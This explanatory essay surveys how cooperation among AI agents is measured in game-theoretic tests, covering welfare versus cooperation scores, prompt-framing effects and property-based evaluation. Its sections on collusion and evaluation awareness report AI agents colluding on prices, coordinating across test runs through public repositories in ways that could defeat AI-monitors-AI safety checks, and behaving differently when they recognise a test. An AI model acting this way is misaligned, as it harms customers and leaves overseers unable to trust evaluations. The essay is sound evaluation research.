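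The same researchers trained a program to recognise strategies such as tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation from a player's moves, but the program can tell these two apart only in games where somebody defects. A model relying on a remembered tit-for-tat would pass a test that only checks whether it punishes defection. An experimenter could lower the chance of another round to 0.3, where a selfish player should defect, and then repeat the test with an unfamiliar game that has the same incentives. A model with a cooperative habit would keep cooperating in both games, while one that relied on a remembered answer would be more likely to cooperate only in the famous game.

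## What can a good cooperation score fail to show?

Most cooperation scores measure how often players cooperate or how close a group comes to full cooperation. Both can rise while the group gets poorer, if it spends more on sanctions than it gains from the added cooperation.

### When more cooperation makes a group poorer

*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) simulates a population of 50 players who meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Some players are punishers, who cooperate and then give up 1 point to take points from a partner who defected. In a separate version, rewarders cooperate and then give up 1 point to reward a partner who also cooperated.

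Suppose the fine is 3 points. When an ordinary cooperator meets a defector, their payoffs add up to 1. When a punisher meets a defector, the punisher gets −2 and the defector gets −1, for a total of −3, compared with 0 for two defectors. The table shows the average payoff in a large population where everyone else defects and a reward is also worth 3 points.

| Share who cooperate | They never sanction | They punish defectors | They reward cooperators |
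|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 2.52 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Unless at least three quarters of its members cooperate, a population with punishers earns less than it would if everyone defected. A cooperation score of 70% would look like a success, but the average payoff would be −0.14.

In the simulations, players occasionally switched strategy at random and otherwise tended to copy higher earners. Punishment usually led to more cooperation than reward did, but reward usually led to higher welfare. Larger fines usually lowered welfare even though punishers paid no more to impose them. The clearest case is when players copy each other almost at random, which makes cooperators, defectors and punishers equally common whatever the fine. Two thirds of the population then cooperate, but the average payoff falls from 0.56 to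 0 as the fine rises from 0 to 5 points.

Rewards have an advantage in this model because the recipient gains more than one point for each point spent. If the recipient gained only one, as in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, rewards would just move points between players, and the last column of the table would match the "never sanction" column.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of a fine, that the defector may behave better next time. In a lasting group, that better behavior can make up for what the fine destroyed, as in the experiments where people who could punish earned more only in long games. The model therefore shows that cooperation and welfare can move in opposite directions, but not that punishment usually makes a lasting group poorer.

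An outside authority that fines defectors can also raise cooperation while lowering welfare. In another version of the model, with only cooperators and defectors, Han and colleagues had an authority fine every defector and subtracted its spending from the population's welfare. When each point it spent took 3 points from defectors, welfare was highest with a fine of about 1.6 points, at which about 80% of players cooperated. An experimenter seeking the most cooperation would have chosen a larger fine.

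A score can account for this by subtracting both the fines and what players spent to impose them. Tang and colleagues' group rewards, for example, leave out both.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Even a score that subtracts sanctions can mislead if it leaves out people the group harms. Suppose the pot in the four-player public goods game pays for a factory, and every 20 tokens in it cause 15 tokens of damage to the neighbours. If all four players give everything, their total rises from 80 tokens to 128, but the neighbours lose 60. Players and neighbours together are 12 tokens worse off, yet the group gets a perfect score. If the players also fine anyone who refuses to contribute, the damage becomes harder to stop.

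*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. This is broader than the word's usual meaning in economics and law, which is secret cooperation at somebody else's expense, often in breach of a rule. Programs can collude without anyone intending it if they learn that it is profitable, and existing laws may not cover this. The paper's definition also includes agents that have no conflict of interest to overcome but work together towards a harmful goal.

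Their main example is the market, where customers benefit when firms fail to cooperate. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high in simulations, and there are signs that they also do so in real markets. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. A study that Hammond and colleagues describe found that these programs raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with some competition. They consider this strong evidence of collusion, although higher margins alone don't show whether the programs would punish a rival for cutting its price.

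Collusion could also defeat safety methods in which one AI system checks another. Most research on AI collusion was speculative or came from simple settings when Hammond and colleagues wrote. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across test runs, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

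Sanctions can also harm a group's own members if they enforce a bad rule. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents sometimes enforced planting a colour that none of them preferred, and people in some cities fined generous contributors.

The ability to cooperate is still desirable, since agents need it to protect a fishery, but a test should check when they use it. In the factory example, each gift of 20 tokens raises the group's total by 12, so contributing is worthwhile overall only if it does less than 12 tokens of damage. An experimenter could tell the agents how much damage each gift does, vary the amount around 12 tokens, and see whether they stop contributing when it exceeds 12. A score based only on the four players' earnings would penalise the agents that stopped.

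### The same game in different words

Language models may play a game differently when only its description changes. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 1,535 short stories based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Each story has the incentives of one of six two-player games, and the model makes a single decision. They counted how often models chose the action that gives the highest total payoff. Two other common measures of welfare favoured the same outcomes in 90% of the stories, so the choice of measure hardly mattered.

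In stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, the 15 models cooperated 47% of the time on average. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Adding payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect, lowering the share of choices that maximised the total payoff by 10.6 percentage points on average. This share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

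A story can add considerations that the payoff table leaves out. In a game about autonomous weapons, a model may refuse to build them because of the risk to civilians, and it could be right to cooperate more for that reason. The bare payoffs and the stories may therefore measure different things, and neither is simply the correct version.

Experiments that change only how the prompt describes the moves avoid this problem. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two prompts for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs. Both tell the model to maximise its points, but one calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. In a similar experiment, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that moralised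 instructions consistently increased cooperation. Changing how earlier rounds were presented to the model had little effect.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate 31 percentage points more when a prompt describes friends sharing something than when it describes business. This estimate is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, because it relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications.

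The order of the options can also affect whether models seem to reach a good equilibrium. In one game that Cobben and colleagues used, two players had to pick the same option without talking. Their success rate was 85% when the options had a fixed order and 10.5 percentage points lower when the order was random. Part of their success had come from choosing whichever option came first.

Experimenters can deal with these effects by running several versions and reporting the full range of results. Huynh and colleagues did this with the game where six players try to avert a disaster. Claude, Gemini and GPT gave about the same amount across several wordings of the prompt. Qwen's players gave about 18 units each with the original prompt, which left the pot just short of its target of 120. When the researchers removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's players gave about 35 each and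 easily reached the target, but they earned less because they gave far more than necessary. Reporting Qwen's success rate for only one of these prompts would have been misleading.

### Recognising a famous game

Memorized text about the prisoner's dilemma could raise or lower a model's cooperation score, since that text might praise cooperation or give defection as the textbook answer. The high rate of defection when only the payoffs are given could come from reproducing that answer or from working it out.

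Renaming the moves can make the game less recognisable. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called them "blue" and "yellow" and used instructions meant to discourage explicit game-theoretic reasoning. Several models still cooperated more than people did, so the familiar labels were not the only reason for their high cooperation. But a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. The study also used only one set of payoffs and compared the models with only one group of people.

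### Weak play that looks like kindness

A model may also cooperate because it doesn't understand how to get what it wants. Huynh and colleagues' results include examples from a game in which giving sometimes helps nobody. When five scripted partners always gave the maximum, the group soon reached its target, and any further gifts were wasted. Grok still gave another 16 units on average after that point, and Qwen gave 8. A score based on contributions would count these gifts as generosity.

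A score based on the group's success would not show the waste either. All-Gemini and all-Grok groups both reached the target in every game. Averaged over all risk levels, Gemini's players had an expected payoff of 20 units each and Grok's only 5, compared with 25.5 under the best possible play.

Some of this waste could come from arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed past contributions but not the running total. Even so, the models' play changed little with the risk of disaster. In the original experiment, by contrast, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

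If a model cooperates because it overlooks a chance to exploit others, a more capable successor may cooperate less. Cobben and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship between their models' capability and how often the models chose the action that was best for the group. Grok was told to maximise its own payoff but still gave when giving was pointless. If a model does this, its cooperation in harder games is weak evidence of its intentions.

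A high score could also come from a skilled player that cooperates until betrayal becomes profitable. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores models' stated reasoning and messages, as well as their moves, in 24 games to detect such players. Another language model does much of the scoring, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice. Xie and colleagues reply that a model that promises to cooperate and then defects is worth flagging whatever its real reasons were. Flagging such contradictions is useful, but a model whose words give no hint of betrayal could still betray its partner later.

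### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test might cooperate to make a good impression, or defect because nobody will really be hurt. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. The models read records of 413 tests and 333 real uses of AI systems and answered questions about which kind each was. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

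These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether a model thinks about being tested while it plays a game, or whether that thought changes its moves. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models. Another model judged whether each sample showed that the player had recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass. The average awareness score was 0.34%, and no model exceeded 2%.

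A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal representation of being tested, and its behaviour on safety tests changed too. Studies of behaviour alone have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which compliance rates differed by more than 1 percentage point for only five of 25 models, and another in which a model's stated awareness of a test had little effect on what it did.

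*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Models might cooperate in social dilemmas because they recognise a test, though there is little evidence of this so far. A prompt that describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in points is obviously artificial. An experimenter could hide the same incentives in an ordinary task, such as sharing computing time with other agents, and check whether the model cooperates equally often.

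### Measuring properties instead of whole games

Even if a group still cooperates after an experimenter has dealt with all of these problems, its success in a small game may not carry over to real use, where agents have more options, more partners and less certainty about the payoffs. Making the game more realistic helps only partly, because when agents fail in a complicated simulation, it is hard to tell whether they were unwilling to cooperate or just bad at the task. Current models have also been trained to be helpful and harmless, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes.

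Some researchers in cooperative AI therefore propose that evaluators spend less effort on running agents through whole dilemmas and more on measuring the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to. These include altruism, spite, patience, trustworthiness and how easily others can exploit an agent. Evaluators would need to measure each property in an agent and find out how it affects groups.

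One property on the list is willingness to punish those who wrong third parties. An evaluator could measure this by showing an agent that one stranger had cheated another and letting it pay to fine the cheater, while varying the price and the strength of the evidence. The agent should gain nothing from the fine, because otherwise it might only be removing a rival. Another property is skill at finding equilibria, which could be tested by giving the agent unfamiliar payoff tables and asking which outcomes are stable. This second test measures ability, while the first measures what an agent tends to do.

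Researchers can use such measurements to predict how groups will behave. In the four-player game where a fine costs 2 tokens and takes 6 from its target, a player does better by giving only if the others are at least 67 percentage points more likely to fine a defector than a giver. If separate tests show that an agent fines 80% of defectors and 5% of givers, a group of such agents should be able to sustain giving. If it fines only 60% of defectors, a selfish member should defect.

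A measured property may not carry over to a game. Several of Huynh and colleagues' models could identify the choice that paid more but did not act on it. Measurements also depend on the details of the question. Rehm's agents were much more willing to remove a member when the removal was delayed and the ballot named nobody, so no single number describes their willingness to impose that sanction. Predictions may also fail if the list of measured properties omits an important one.

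Simulations can reveal failures that a good cooperation score does not show. If agents that fine 80% of defectors in separate tests stop giving when they play together, the explanation of their cooperation is incomplete. Xie and colleagues defend simple games on related grounds, arguing that when a model fails, it is easier in a repeated prisoner's dilemma than in an open-ended environment to work out whether it misjudged its partner, chose badly or communicated badly.

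Simulations can also compare institutions by giving the same agents different rules. Cobben and colleagues added five arrangements to their stories and tested six models. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of choices that were best for the group from 62% to 93%, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. Crashes in this game rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. When models learned that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight.

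Contracts did best in CoopEval, where models wrote and voted on their own contracts, but worst on average in Cobben and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt described an arrangement already in place. The mediators also differed, and Cobben and colleagues' models may simply have followed the mediator's recommendation. A comparison therefore supports conclusions only about the versions and models tested, not about contracts or mediators in general.

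| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| An agent can find the equilibria of unfamiliar games | Separate tests with many new payoff tables |
| An agent will pay to punish someone who cheated a third party | Separate tests that vary the price, the evidence and the wording |
| Willingness to punish makes a group cooperate | Simulations that change this willingness and keep everything else the same |
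| A group does better under one rule than another | Simulations that give the same agents each rule and count sanctions and harm to outsiders |
| Agents will cooperate in real use | Both kinds of test, checked against records of what agents do in real use |

Such records would need to cover meetings between agents from different developers. Cobben and colleagues' main results come from models paired with copies of themselves. When different models were paired, scores were 6 percentage points lower on average, and the most cooperative models' scores dropped the most.
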